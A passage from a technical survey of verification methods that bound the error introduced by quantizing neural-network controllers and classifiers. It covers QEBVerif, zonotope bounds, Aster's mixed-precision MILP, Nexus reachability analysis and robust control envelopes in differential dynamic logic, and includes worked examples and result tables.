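At 8 and 10 bits and a radius of 3, the symbolic intervals are on average only 0.01 wide, compared with about 3.6 for subtraction. At 4 bits, the symbolic intervals are much wider than the subtracted ones, at 146 compared with 0.7. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the coarse rounding steps, whose errors enter the symbolic expressions at every hidden layer and are magnified in the next. Subtraction gives narrower intervals at 4 bits than at 8 or 10, probably because every weight smaller than 0.125 rounds to zero at 4 bits, so interval arithmetic finds a very narrow output range for the quantized network.

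More bits don't help with large activations. In these ACAS Xu networks, the hidden activations always have two bits before the binary point, so the largest value they can hold is just under 4 at every width. Going from 4 bits to 10 makes the steps 64 times finer but leaves the clamping error about the same.

For MNIST, they took 30 test images, a radius of 3 and five error bounds from 1 to 8, which gives 150 tasks per network. These are the tasks that the symbolic analysis proved:

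| Hidden layers | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | 10 bits | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 neurons | 88 | 130 | 136 | 139 | 1.3 s |
| 2 × 100 | 49 | 88 | 108 | 112 | 3 s |
| 3 × 100 | 1 | 70 | 86 | 92 | 5 s |
| 2 × 512 | 35 | 102 | 128 | 131 | 22 s |
| 4 × 1,024 | 1 | 22 | 27 | 31 | 270–310 s |

Depth seems to reduce the number of proved tasks more than width does. The network with three layers of 100 neurons has fewer proved tasks at every bit-width than the one with two layers of 512 neurons. Subtraction proved at most 66 tasks for the smallest network and at most two for any of the others.

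Zhang and colleagues ran the whole process on 2,700 tasks, using the ACAS Xu network at the three smallest radii and the four smaller MNIST networks, with an hour for each task and up to 24 processor threads. The symbolic analysis alone proved 1,625 tasks, or 60.19%. Adding the exact search raised the share to 85.67%, and giving the solver the difference intervals as well raised it to 88.59%. These extra constraints slowed the solver on some tasks but settled 79 more in total. After an hour, 308 tasks were still unsolved.

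The experiments cover networks of 310 to 4,890 neurons, but the largest is used only in the first stage. The exact search goes up to 1,818 neurons. QEBVerif is complete in theory, but in practice it left about one task in nine unsolved for networks of this size.

All of these tasks bound only the predicted class's score, although the first stage computes an interval for every output. Proving that the predicted class never changes would require either using the other classes' intervals too or redefining d as the change in the predicted class's lead over another class. Redefining d looks like a small change to the program, but it would require one search for each of the other classes.

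### Do error and robustness go together?

Zhang and colleagues also used the tool to ask whether networks with larger quantization errors are less robust. They took the MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons and quantized it to 4 bits and to 8 bits. For each version, they used the same 30 images with radii of 3, 5 and 7, which gives 90 input regions.

For every region, QEBVerif tried nine error bounds between 0.5 and 5.0. The true maximum error lies between the largest bound that failed and the smallest that held, which is a narrower range than the first stage could give. A second, separate MILP checked whether the quantized network was robust on the same region.

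The 8-bit version was more robust than the 4-bit one and generally had much smaller errors. As the radius grew, the 8-bit version stayed robust and its errors barely changed, while the 4-bit version became less robust and its errors rose significantly. Zhang and colleagues speculate that there "may be some correlation" between robustness and error size. They suggest that when quantization steps are coarse, a small change to the input can move hidden neurons to a different step and so grow on its way to the output. They propose using the error bound to guide the choice of quantization scheme.

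The evidence for this is weak because it comes from two versions of one small network, and a cut in the number of bits could worsen both error and robustness without either causing the other. The trend with radius is partly inevitable, because a region of radius 7 contains the region of radius 3 around the same image. Its maximum error therefore cannot be smaller, and a network that fails on the smaller region must also fail on the larger one. A better test would fix the bit-width and the radius and check whether the images with the largest errors are the ones on which the network is not robust. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the two versions as a whole. Giacobbe and colleagues found reversals on individual images, so the error bound is at best a rough guide to robustness.

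### Zonotopes and the round-and-clamp step

Debbas and colleagues replace only the fast first stage, and they enclose the values in zonotopes. In a zonotope, every number is a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, called noise symbols, each of which lies between −1 and 1. The inputs of the small network above, with a radius of 3, are

x₁ = 0.6 + 0.2s₁ and x₂ = 0.4 + 0.2s₂

The sum entering the second hidden neuron is then −0.1 − 0.14s₁ + 0.16s₂. The sizes of the coefficients of s₁ and s₂ add up to 0.3, so the sum ranges from −0.4 to 0.2, which is 0.3 on either side of −0.1. Weighted sums lose no information, because a weighted sum of such expressions is another expression of the same kind.

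ReLU is not linear, so the method must approximate it when the sum z can have either sign. It draws two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l) that enclose the graph of ReLU from z's lower limit l to its upper limit u. A new noise symbol represents the output's position between the lines. In the example, the slope is 1/3 and the output becomes z/3 + 0.067 + 0.067s₃. This expression can fall to −0.133, although ReLU's output is never negative.

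Constrained zonotopes fix this by adding two inequalities for each such neuron, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, written in terms of the noise symbols. With these constraints, adding up coefficients no longer gives the range, so the method must solve two linear programs for each output, one for the lowest possible value and one for the highest. If a program takes longer than two seconds, the method uses the looser plain bound, which is still sound.

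The quantized network rounds each sum and then clamps it to the range from 0 to C, the largest integer its format allows. Debbas and colleagues treat the two operations as one function, a staircase with a flat stretch at either end, and enclose it between a single pair of parallel lines. Enclosing the operations one after the other would introduce a new noise symbol for each. The slope of the lines depends on where the interval from l to u falls, with six cases: entirely below the staircase, entirely above it, within it, across its lower end, across its upper end, and across both.

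Suppose the sum lies between −2 and 3.2 steps and the ceiling is far away. The staircase is 0 up to 0.5 and then climbs to 3. The best slope is 2/3, and the lines are

y = (2/3)x − 1/3 and y = (2/3)x + 4/3

The upper line touches the staircase at x = −2 and at the last jump, x = 2.5, and the lower line touches it at x = 0.5. The vertical gap between the lines is 1.67. Enclosing the rounding first and then the clamp would give a gap of about 2.09 and use two noise symbols instead of one. The constrained version adds y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 3.

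Debbas and colleagues prove that no other pair of parallel lines encloses the staircase more tightly. They also derive inequalities that shrink the enclosure to the smallest convex shape around the staircase. In their tests, these inequalities narrowed the final error intervals by less than 1% and slowed the runs considerably, so they left them out of the main method. Both optimality results concern a single neuron, so the enclosure of a whole network can still be loose.

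The method computes the error by passing one zonotope through the reference network and another through the quantized one, then subtracting the first from the second. The two zonotopes share no noise symbols, and each inequality involves only one of the networks. The lowest possible error is therefore the lowest quantized output minus the highest reference output. This is the subtraction of separate ranges that QEBVerif was designed to avoid, though with much tighter ranges. Debbas and colleagues also tried plain zonotopes that share the input symbols between the two networks, but the average width barely changed, from 361.11 to 361.18.

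### The 150 comparison runs

They compared their method with QEBVerif's symbolic analysis on ten ACAS Xu networks, using 6, 8 and 10 bits and five radii around the same input point. Each width in the table is an average over the five scores, ten networks and three bit-widths.

| Method | r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 13 | r = 19 | r = 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain zonotope | 2.3 (1 ms) | 7.7 (1 ms) | 175.0 (3 ms) | 512.2 (1 ms) | 1,108.4 (3 ms) |
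| Constrained zonotope | 1.4 (94 ms) | 4.7 (170 ms) | 111.9 (413 ms) | 326.5 (541 ms) | 705.6 (691 ms) |
| Symbolic QEBVerif | 8.5 (422 ms) | 14.9 (485 ms) | 74.0 (611 ms) | 194.4 (641 ms) | 435.0 (660 ms) |

Constrained zonotopes give clearly tighter bounds than the symbolic analysis at radii 3 and 6, but looser ones from 13 upwards. Plain zonotopes are looser than constrained ones everywhere but almost 300 times faster than the symbolic analysis on average. Some of the speed difference may come from the programming languages, since Zhang and colleagues wrote their tool in Python and Debbas and colleagues wrote theirs in Julia.

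The zonotopes' advantage at small radii comes mostly from the 6-bit networks. At radius 6, the constrained zonotopes average 5.1 at 6 bits, compared with 34.3 for the symbolic analysis. At 8 bits the zonotopes average 5.1 and the symbolic analysis 7.6, but at 10 bits the symbolic analysis does better, with 2.8 against 3.7. This fits the 4-bit failure in Zhang and colleagues' table, since the symbolic expressions handle coarse rounding worst. Debbas and colleagues did not test 4 bits, where zonotopes might have helped most.

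At radius 19, the zonotope widths change by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, even though making the steps 16 times finer should shrink a bound on quantization error. So almost all of the width at this radius comes from the size of the input region, as one would expect from subtracting two separate ranges. The symbolic analysis still improves with more bits here.

The comparison leaves out QEBVerif's exact search, which could tighten the bounds of either method at the price of much longer runs.

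### Which widths could support a safety claim

ACAS Xu picks the advisory with the lowest score. If the errors of all five scores lie in the same interval of width w, quantization cannot change the advisory when the lowest score is more than w below the others throughout the input region. Using the averages above, the gap that guarantees this is about 1.4 at radius 3 and about 706 at radius 26 with the constrained zonotopes, and about 8.5 and 435 with the symbolic analysis.

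How these figures compare with the actual leads depends on the region, and neither study measures the leads. Zhang and colleagues chose error bounds from 0.05 to 0.4 as worth proving for these networks, which hints at how tight a useful bound should be. By that standard, widths of 74 and more, which are all that either fast method achieves from radius 13 upwards, are far too coarse. The width of 1.4 at radius 3 might be enough where one advisory is clearly the best. The limit of 1,500 in the "clear of conflict" property is not a suitable comparison because it is in the original units of the scores, whereas these experiments use rescaled inputs (the centre's coordinates lie between −0.5 and −0.2) and very probably rescaled scores.

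The strongest candidates are Zhang and colleagues' results at 10 bits and radius 3, where they proved every task, including those with a bound of 0.05. If that bound held for all five scores, a lead of just over 0.1 would be enough, but they proved it only for the predicted advisory's score, on one network. The very tight bounds may not be typical. Using the same symbolic analysis at 10 bits and radius 6, Zhang and colleagues found a mean width of 0.06, while Debbas and colleagues found 2.8 when they averaged over all five scores and ten networks.

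The zonotope method can also verify safety directly on the quantized network, as Lechner and colleagues do, because it bounds that network's scores before computing the difference between the two networks.

### One format for every layer

Neither method, as published, lets the bit-width differ from layer to layer. Zhang and colleagues define one format for the inputs, one for the weights, one for the biases and one for the hidden activations. Their definition would allow W4A8 throughout a network, but not 4-bit weights in one layer and 8-bit weights in the next. Debbas and colleagues adopt the same definition, and both groups test only networks whose weights and activations have equal widths.

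The mathematics does not seem to require this. The calculation applies the half-step of rounding error and the ceiling t one layer at a time, so each layer could have its own values, provided the scaling between layers matched.

Checking a mixed assignment is much easier than finding a good one, though. An ACAS Xu network has seven layers of weights, and Jiang and Lyu allow 25 bit-width pairs per layer, which gives about six billion possible assignments. Bounding the error of all of them around a single input point would take about 70 days with plain zonotopes, at a millisecond each, and 18 years with constrained zonotopes, at 94 milliseconds each.

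## Aster: choosing mixed bit-widths to meet a given error bound

If a formula gives the error bound in terms of the bit-widths, a solver can find the widths that use the fewest resources while keeping the bound below a chosen limit, without checking six billion assignments one at a time. *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues, 2023) presents Aster, a tool that does this for fully connected networks with ReLU or linear activations. The user supplies a trained network, a range for each input and a target error. Aster returns a fixed-point program whose layers can have different widths and whose outputs provably stay within the target error of the reference network's outputs.

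Aster and QEBVerif's exact search both use mixed-integer linear programming. QEBVerif searches for an input on which two given networks disagree, so its program has variables for the inputs and the neurons. Aster's program has variables for the bit-widths but none for the inputs, because Aster assumes the worst possible rounding at every step.

### Integer bits and overflow

Aster first fixes the number of bits before the binary point. Interval arithmetic gives a range for every weighted sum and for every result after the bias, and Aster assigns enough integer bits to hold that range. Lohar and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose inputs lie between −10 and 10 and between −5 and 5:

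h₁ = ReLU(0.1x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 1)

h₂ = ReLU(0.2x₁ + 0.15x₂ + 2)

y = 0.1h₁ + 0.2h₂ + 0.5

The weighted sums in the first layer lie between −2.75 and 2.75. Three integer bits, including the sign, are enough because they cover −4 to 4. With the biases added, the values lie between −1 and 4.75, which takes four bits.

These ranges assume exact arithmetic, and rounding could push a value outside the range of its format. The program therefore includes an overflow constraint for each operation, which requires the exact range, widened by the error accumulated so far, to fit within the format. In the example, the first layer's sums have a margin of 1.25 on either side, which is probably far larger than the rounding errors. QEBVerif allows values to be clamped and includes the resulting error in its bound. Aster rules out clamping, so its bound contains only rounding errors.

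To save time on large networks, Aster uses one range for all the inputs of a layer, one for all its weights and one for all its biases. In the example, this would widen the first layer's sums to between −4 and 4. Lohar and colleagues report seeing no significant effect on their results.

### The error recursion

The number of fractional bits must still be chosen. For layer i, let dᵢ be the number of fractional bits in the weighted sums and bᵢ the number after adding the bias. All neurons in a layer share these two numbers. Aster's programs drop surplus bits instead of rounding to the nearest step, so a result with d fractional bits can be off by up to a whole step, 2^−d, rather than half a step.

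Errors from the previous layer enter through the weights. If every input to a neuron is off by at most e, the weighted sum is off by at most e times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Let Aᵢ be the largest such sum for any neuron in layer i. ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so the error eᵢ after layer i satisfies

eᵢ ≤ Aᵢ·eᵢ₋₁ + 2^−dᵢ + 2^−bᵢ

The error after the last layer must not exceed the target. The bound on this error has the same form as the bound for the feedback loop, with Aᵢ in place of L. A layer with Aᵢ above 1 can magnify the errors it receives, so precision in early layers matters more when the later weights are large.

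The published formula differs from this recursion in the first layer, where it adds the input error e₀ without multiplying it by A₁. Omitting this factor is safe only if A₁ is at most 1 or the inputs are exact, as they are in the example.

### Making the powers of two linear

The recursion contains 2^−d, which is not linear in d. But d is a whole number from a short list, say 4 to 8, so the program can have one 0–1 variable for each possible value:

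z₄ + z₅ + z₆ + z₇ + z₈ = 1

d = 4z₄ + 5z₅ + 6z₆ + 7z₇ + 8z₈

2^−d = z₄/16 + z₅/32 + z₆/64 + z₇/128 + z₈/256

Exactly one variable equals 1, and it selects both the width and its error without approximation. If each width can range from 10 to 32 bits, a layer needs 46 of these variables, however many neurons it has. The largest network that Lohar and colleagues tested has 44,545 parameters but only four layers of weights, so 184 variables cover about 78 billion possible assignments.

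The solver minimizes the total cost of all layers, where layer i costs

nᵢ₋₁·nᵢ·Q·dᵢ + max(dᵢ, bᵢ) + bᵢ

Here nᵢ₋₁ and nᵢ are the numbers of inputs and neurons, and Q is the user's guess at the word length of the weights. A guess is used because the true word length depends on dᵢ, and multiplying two unknowns would make the cost nonlinear. A bad guess can lead to a program with a higher cost than necessary, but it cannot violate the error bound, because Q appears only in the cost. The maximum is also nonlinear, so a new variable replaces it. This variable must be at least dᵢ and at least bᵢ, and minimizing the cost pushes it down to the larger of the two.

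Solvers also make rounding errors, so they accept solutions that violate constraints by less than some tolerance. Lohar and colleagues give a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ for Gurobi and CPLEX, another commercial solver. The step size at 20 fractional bits is about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, so a solver with that tolerance could treat the error at 20 bits or more as zero. If the target were 10⁻⁵, it could also accept an assignment whose error bound exceeds the target by 10%. Aster uses the solver SCIP with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵, far below the step size of about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ at 32 fractional bits.

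Recomputing the recursion in exact fractions for the chosen widths would be a further safeguard, because the error bound would then no longer depend on the solver's arithmetic. The recomputation takes only a few operations per layer.

### Solving the example

Suppose the target error is 0.1, Q is 8 and every width must be between 4 and 8 fractional bits. Lohar and colleagues multiply the first layer's error by 0.35, which gives the constraint

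0.35·(2^−d₁ + 2^−b₁) + 2^−d₂ + 2^−b₂ ≤ 0.1

and the cost

32d₁ + max(d₁, b₁) + b₁ + 16d₂ + max(d₂, b₂) + b₂

They set the problem up without giving its solution, but it is small enough to solve by hand. These are four of the 625 possible assignments:

| d₁, b₁ | d₂, b₂ | Error bound | Cost | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 0.169 | 208 | No |
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0.084 | 260 | Yes |
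| 4, 5 | 5, 5 | 0.095 | 228 | Yes |
| 4, 5 | 4, 8 | 0.099 | 218 | Yes |

Using four bits everywhere gives an error bound of 0.35·0.125 + 0.125 = 0.169, which is too large. Using five bits everywhere halves the bound but raises the cost to 260.

The last row is the cheapest assignment that meets the target. An extra bit in the weighted sums costs 32 in the first layer and 16 in the output layer, because it affects every multiplication. An extra bit after the bias usually costs only 2. It is therefore cheapest to leave both sums at the minimum of 4 bits and reduce the error in the bias additions, which gives

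0.35·(0.0625 + 0.03125) + 0.0625 + 0.0039 = 0.0992

Using 6 and 7 bits after the biases instead of 5 and 8 also gives an objective value of 218, and every other assignment that meets the target gives a higher value.

The factor 0.35 seems to be a mistake. It is the largest absolute weight sum in the first layer, 0.2 + 0.15, but the first layer's error passes through the output layer's weights, which add up to 0.3. Lohar and colleagues' general formula also gives 0.3, and with that factor the lowest cost is 216. The error bound still holds here because 0.35 is larger than 0.3, but in a network whose later weights are larger than its earlier ones, the same mistake would make the proven bound too small.

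### The weights come last

The solver has now chosen widths for the sums but not for the weights. The weights and intermediate results must be precise enough for each finished sum to be off by at most 2^−d. Aster achieves this with an existing method for fixed-point sums of products. If a sum has p terms, the running total keeps d + ⌈log₂ p⌉ + 1 fractional bits. Each weight needs that many fractional bits plus the number of integer bits in the input it multiplies.

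In the example's first layer, d is 4 and p is 2, so the running total keeps 6 fractional bits. The larger input has 5 integer bits, so its weights need 11 fractional bits, or 12 bits with the sign. A sum with 4 fractional bits therefore needs weights longer than the 8 bits assumed in the cost.

The running total may overflow without affecting the result, as long as the final sum fits in the range. In the usual binary format for signed integers, a number that passes the top of the range wraps around to the bottom, and adding the remaining terms brings it back to the correct value.

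QEBVerif starts with short weights and measures the error they cause, whereas Aster starts with the error allowed in each sum and gives the weights enough bits to stay within it. Aster's approach tends to produce long weights, and Lohar and colleagues acknowledge that the bit-widths inside the sums are sometimes larger than necessary.

### Daisy's search

Lohar and colleagues compare Aster with Daisy, a general tool for analysing and optimizing numerical programs. *Sound Mixed-Precision Optimization with Rewriting* (Darulova, Horn and Sharma, 2017) describes Daisy's search method, which adapts a technique for finding the smallest input that makes a program fail.

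The search starts with every variable at the higher of two precisions. If the error bound is already too large, the search stops. Otherwise, it lowers all the variables at once. If that fails, it splits the list of variables in half and tries lowering each half while the other stays high, then splits any half that fails, and so on. It uses a cost function to choose the best valid assignment it found. To use a third precision, the search runs again on the variables it lowered.

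An earlier tool, Precimonious, used the same search but estimated errors by running the program on random inputs, which guarantees nothing about other inputs. Darulova and colleagues replaced these runs with a sound error analysis. They compute the ranges in exact arithmetic only once, because these do not depend on the precision, but they must recalculate the error for every candidate assignment.

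In Lohar and colleagues' comparison, Daisy starts from the lowest uniform width that meets the target, which is 5 fractional bits in the example above. Lowering all four widths to 4 fails. Lowering only the first layer's widths gives an error bound of 0.106, and lowering only the output layer's gives 0.147, so both fail too. The search then lowers each width by itself and succeeds only with the two in the first layer. The better of these two results is the third row of the table, with a cost of 228. The search misses the assignment with a cost of 218 because that assignment raises a width above the starting point.

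Darulova and colleagues tested the search on formulas with 7 to 73 arithmetic operations. A neural network has thousands. The version of Daisy in the comparison cannot handle matrices, so Lohar and colleagues had to write each operation on its own line, which took about 134,000 lines for the largest network.

### Results on 18 controllers

The 18 test networks control pendulums, cars, drones and aircraft, and have 60 to 44,545 parameters. Most come from a verification competition for control systems. Lohar and colleagues gave each run five hours and used two error targets, 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵. They compiled the programs for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be configured for a particular program, and counted the clock cycles each network took to run once. The table shows some of the results for mixed widths and the 10⁻³ target.

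| Controller | Parameters | Daisy: search time | Aster: search time | Daisy: cycles | Aster: cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 60 | 4 s | 2 s | 12 | 12 |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | 375 | 197 s | 2 s | 24 | 25 |
| Cruise control, 3 hidden layers | 980 | 292 s | 7 s | 49 | 44 |
| Drone, smallest version | 3,457 | 34 min | 51 s | 62 | 48 |
| Unicycle | 3,500 | 2 h 46 min | 50 s | 178 | 27 |
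| Oscillation control | 20,800 | over 5 h | 48 min | – | 13,158 |
| Drone, largest version | 44,545 | over 5 h | 3 h 49 min | – | failed to compile |

The unicycle network steers a simple model of a car and has one hidden layer of 500 neurons. Aster gave the network's variables, constants and operations widths of 18, 19, 20, 21, 24, 30 and 34 bits. The resulting program took 27 cycles, while Daisy's took 178, whether its widths were uniform or mixed.

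This is by far the largest difference. For nine networks at this target, both tools produced a program that compiled. Aster's was faster for five, equally fast for two and slightly slower for two. The very high cycle count for the oscillation controller has another cause. The written-out program was too long to compile within five hours, so Lohar and colleagues compiled a short version with loops, which runs more slowly.

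A program that runs in fewer cycles does not always use fewer bits. Aster's program for the three-layer cruise controller has a cost about 65% higher than Daisy's under Daisy's cost function, which counts each variable separately. Its cost is 19% lower than Daisy's under Aster's own function, which bases the cost of a whole layer on its longest width. Lohar and colleagues say that an entirely fair comparison is impossible because the tools optimize different things. They used a version of Daisy from March 2021. Daisy's project page lists a 2023 method for analysing programs with data structures, so a newer version might handle networks better.

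When a solution existed, the solver took at most 0.15 seconds to choose the widths, even for the largest networks. Most of Aster's running time goes on other steps, presumably computing ranges and generating the program.

The precision of the inputs made a large difference to how many networks Aster could handle:

| Fractional bits in the inputs | Networks meeting 10⁻³ | Networks meeting 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
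| 20 | 11 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| 32 | 15 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

With 20 fractional bits, each input can be off by about 10⁻⁶. If the later layers together magnify errors more than tenfold, the input error alone is enough to exceed the 10⁻⁵ target.

A collision-avoidance network called VCAS and the cruise controllers with 7 and 10 hidden layers were infeasible under every setting, including those with exact inputs. Lohar and colleagues found that the ranges inside these networks had grown to about 10⁹. Depth seems to matter more than size, because the cruise controllers with 3 and 5 hidden layers were feasible. Size does not explain the failures, since the largest drone controller has 23 times as many parameters as VCAS and did get an assignment.

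Aster reports that the VCAS problem is infeasible for the original inputs, but it found an assignment in 16 seconds when only one input range was narrowed, from between −133 and −129 to between −130 and −129. The error recursion uses only the weights and the fractional bits, so this change does not affect it. The infeasibility must therefore come from the ranges and the overflow constraint. Since interval arithmetic overestimates ranges, a safe assignment may still exist for the original inputs.

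None of these results comes close to 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. For a target of 10⁻³, the output layer's sums need at least 10 fractional bits, because truncating them to nine can cause an error of almost 0.002.

### Where the target comes from

Lohar and colleagues prove that whenever the optimization succeeds, the error stays within the target for every input in the stated ranges. The theorem does not involve a safety property. They expect the error target to come from a separate proof that the real-valued controller is safe, since such proofs can often allow for a limited error in the controller's commands.

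Their experiments do not include that step. The 18 networks came without error bounds, so Lohar and colleagues used 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵ for all of them, values they considered reasonable for embedded controllers. Whether an error of 10⁻³ is acceptable depends on what the output controls. The drone networks set a motor speed in revolutions per minute. If the output is in those units, 10⁻³ is probably much stricter than necessary and makes Aster use more bits than the controller needs.

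The same error could be too large for another controller, especially one whose feedback loop magnifies earlier errors. The stated input ranges must also include every state the quantized controller can reach. Outside those ranges, there may be too few integer bits, and a finished sum that overflows can change from a large positive number to a large negative one.

Lohar and colleagues leave the link between numerical error and correct classification to future work. The margin condition provides one such link by turning a proven margin into a target error. For controllers, the target can come from a safety proof that still holds under a known command error, and other researchers have used Daisy to choose bit-widths after such a proof.

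## Proving a controller safe first, then fitting its bit-widths

Aster needs an error target that has been shown to be safe, and two later systems supply one. Both prove that a machine stays safe even if every command from its controller is off by up to some fixed amount, then pass that amount to a quantizer as the target. The earlier system, Nexus, proves safety for a limited time, while the later one proves it for unlimited time but requires somebody to first write and prove a rule for which commands are safe.

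### Reachability with room for error

*Towards Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Harikishan, Ghosh and Lohar, 2024) presents Nexus, which connects Aster to the reachability analyser POLAR-Express. Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible initial states and computes, for each control step, a set containing every state the machine could be in. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the machine is safe over the period analysed.

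POLAR-Express describes each set with a polynomial and an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. At every step, Nexus widens the remainder of the network's output by ε in both directions. For example, if the remainder is ±0.002 and ε is 0.001, the widened remainder is ±0.003. The next set then contains every state that could follow from a command within ε of the reference network's command.

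A quantized controller that stays within the error bound keeps the system's state inside these sets. The state starts in the first set, and because the controller's command there is off by at most ε, the next state lies in the second, and so on. Nexus also uses the sets to get the input ranges that Aster needs, by taking the lowest and highest value of each state variable over all the steps. The ranges therefore include the states that the quantized controller reaches as it drifts from the reference path.

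Harikishan and colleagues demonstrate this on a pendulum balanced on a cart. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The cart starts at a position between 0.10 and 0.11 with the other three values at zero, and all four must stay between −0.2 and 0.2 for one second. The controller acts every 0.05 seconds, which makes 20 steps. With ε = 10⁻⁵, Nexus proved the property and obtained these ranges:

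| State variable | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Cart position | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Cart velocity | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum angle | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Angular velocity | −0.12 | 0.02 |

Even the largest deviation, an angular velocity of −0.12, is well short of the limit. The pendulum also passed with ε = 10⁻³ and might still pass with a much larger one, but Nexus checks only the error the user gives it. Increasing ε until the analysis fails would be an easy way to save bits, since each doubling of ε saves roughly one fractional bit.

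### Twelve controllers

Harikishan and colleagues tested Nexus on 12 of Aster's benchmark controllers with two error bounds. They gave the inputs 20 fractional bits for the 10⁻³ bound and 32 for the 10⁻⁵ bound. Where the table gives a number of cycles, Nexus both proved the system safe and produced a program for it.

| Controller | Parameters | ε = 10⁻³ | ε = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 60 | 12 cycles | 14 cycles |
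| Mountain car | 336 | unsafe | 25 cycles |
| Single pendulum | 775 | 23 cycles | 27 cycles |
| Double pendulum, version 1 | 825 | 26 cycles | 27 cycles |
| Double pendulum, version 2 | 825 | 26 cycles | 28 cycles |
| Cruise control, 3 hidden layers | 980 | 40 cycles | 39 cycles |
| Cruise control, 5 hidden layers | 1,820 | safe, no program | 63 cycles |
| Cruise control, 7 hidden layers | 2,660 | safe, no program | safe, no program |
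| Unicycle | 3,500 | analysis failed | analysis failed |
| Cruise control, 10 hidden layers | 3,920 | analysis failed | analysis failed |
| Airplane | 13,540 | unsafe | unsafe |
| Oscillation control | 20,800 | unsafe | unsafe |

The controller for the mountain car (a car that must build up momentum to climb a hill) is the only one whose safety result depends on the error bound. Its tolerance, as far as this analysis can establish, lies between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³.

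For the five-layer cruise controller, Nexus found a program for the strict bound but none for the loose one. This is because the loose bound was used with coarser inputs, and the analysis magnifies their error through the five layers until no choice of widths meets even the 10⁻³ target. The two columns therefore differ in input precision as well as ε.

For the unicycle and the ten-layer cruise controller, the computed sets grew too large to prove anything. The "unsafe" results for the airplane and the oscillation controller apply to the starting states and properties Harikishan and colleagues chose, and could change with different starting states.

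A successful run took between 3 and 66 seconds. Nexus also rewrites Aster's program as nested loops that the compiler can run in parallel, which cut the five-layer cruise controller from 99 cycles to 63. The reduction is much larger for big networks. The oscillation controller, which nobody had proved safe, went from 604 cycles to 41. The largest controller with both a proof and a program has 1,820 parameters.

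### From one second to unlimited time

The pendulum proof covers only the first second. In his thesis on Nexus, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems under Precision Errors*, Harikishan (2024) describes the guarantee as holding "up to a given time bound".

Hellwig (2025), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, notes that the computed sets generally diverge or become too loose as the time limit grows, and that proving safety for unlimited time needs an inductive argument. One such argument would show that the last set fits inside the first, so that the same proof could be repeated indefinitely. This can't work for the pendulum as stated, because its first set has a velocity of exactly zero and its last set has some spread in velocity.

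*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) uses a different inductive argument. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that specifies which commands are allowed in each state. An envelope usually allows many commands, so it describes a family of controllers. One proof that the machine stays safe under any sequence of allowed commands covers every controller in the family.

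They write the proof in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that combine discrete decisions with differential equations. A safety guarantee has the form

pre → [(ctl; env)*] post

Here ctl chooses any command that the envelope allows, and env runs the physics until the next command. The star means "repeat any number of times". The formula means that if pre holds at the start, post holds after every possible run. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every allowed command preserves through the next control cycle.

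Given such a proof, we only need to check that the network controller's command is one the envelope allows in every state that satisfies the invariant. The check concerns a single decision, so we don't have to track sets of states through time, with bounds that can loosen along the way. However, it assumes exact arithmetic, and Teuber and colleagues set out to remove that assumption.

### The robot and the wall

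Their running example is a robot in a corridor at a distance p from a wall. Once per control cycle, which lasts at most T, the controller sets the speed v towards the wall. Suppose the robot can only move forwards. The envelope is

0 ≤ v ≤ Vmax and T·v ≤ p

In one cycle, the robot covers at most T·v, so p never falls below zero. The proof is correct in exact arithmetic, but the envelope fails under any error in v. At the wall, the only allowed speed is 0, so an error of δ can move the robot up to T·δ into the wall.

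Stopping earlier only delays the collision. Suppose the robot stops a centimetre from the wall, the error is 1 millimetre per second, and a cycle lasts a second. In the worst case, each command of 0 moves the robot 1 millimetre closer, and it reaches the wall after ten cycles. No controller can prevent this, because the robot cannot undo an error.

Now let the robot reverse:

−Vmax ≤ v ≤ Vmax and T·v ≤ p

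At the wall, the controller can choose v = −δ. The actual speed then lies between −2δ and 0, and the envelope allows this whole range if 2δ ≤ Vmax. Teuber and colleagues prove that the envelope tolerates any error up to Vmax/2. If a second wall stands at a distance W from the first, the robot must not back into it, so they also need T·δ ≤ W/2.

### A game against the errors

Teuber and colleagues define robustness as a game with two players, whose names come from an existing logic of games. Demon chooses the commands. Angel chooses the errors and, within the laws of motion, what the environment does. In spite of the names, Demon is the one trying to keep the machine safe. The envelope is robust if Demon can always win:

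pre → [(angel_pre; ctlᵈ; angel_post; env)*] post

The step angel_pre disturbs the sensor reading before the controller acts, and angel_post disturbs the command afterwards. The superscript d means that Demon chooses the command. Each state therefore needs at least one allowed command that remains safe whatever Angel does to it, whereas the original safety formula required every allowed command to be safe.

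Solving such games directly is hard, and the general problem is undecidable. The first theorem replaces the game with a condition on a single round. Let s be the true state, r the sensor reading, u the chosen command and w the command that the machine actually carries out. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is

∀s ∀r ∃u ∀w: Inv(s) ∧ Sense(s, r) → Allowed(r, u) ∧ (Act(u, w) → Allowed(s, w))

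Demon wins the game if, for every state that satisfies the invariant and every reading that the sensor error permits, there is an allowed command u such that everything the machine might do instead of u is also allowed in the true state. This condition involves only real arithmetic, so an algorithm can always decide whether it holds.

The forward-only robot fails the condition at s = 0, because the only candidate for u is 0 and w = δ is not allowed there. The robot that can reverse satisfies the condition with u = −δ.

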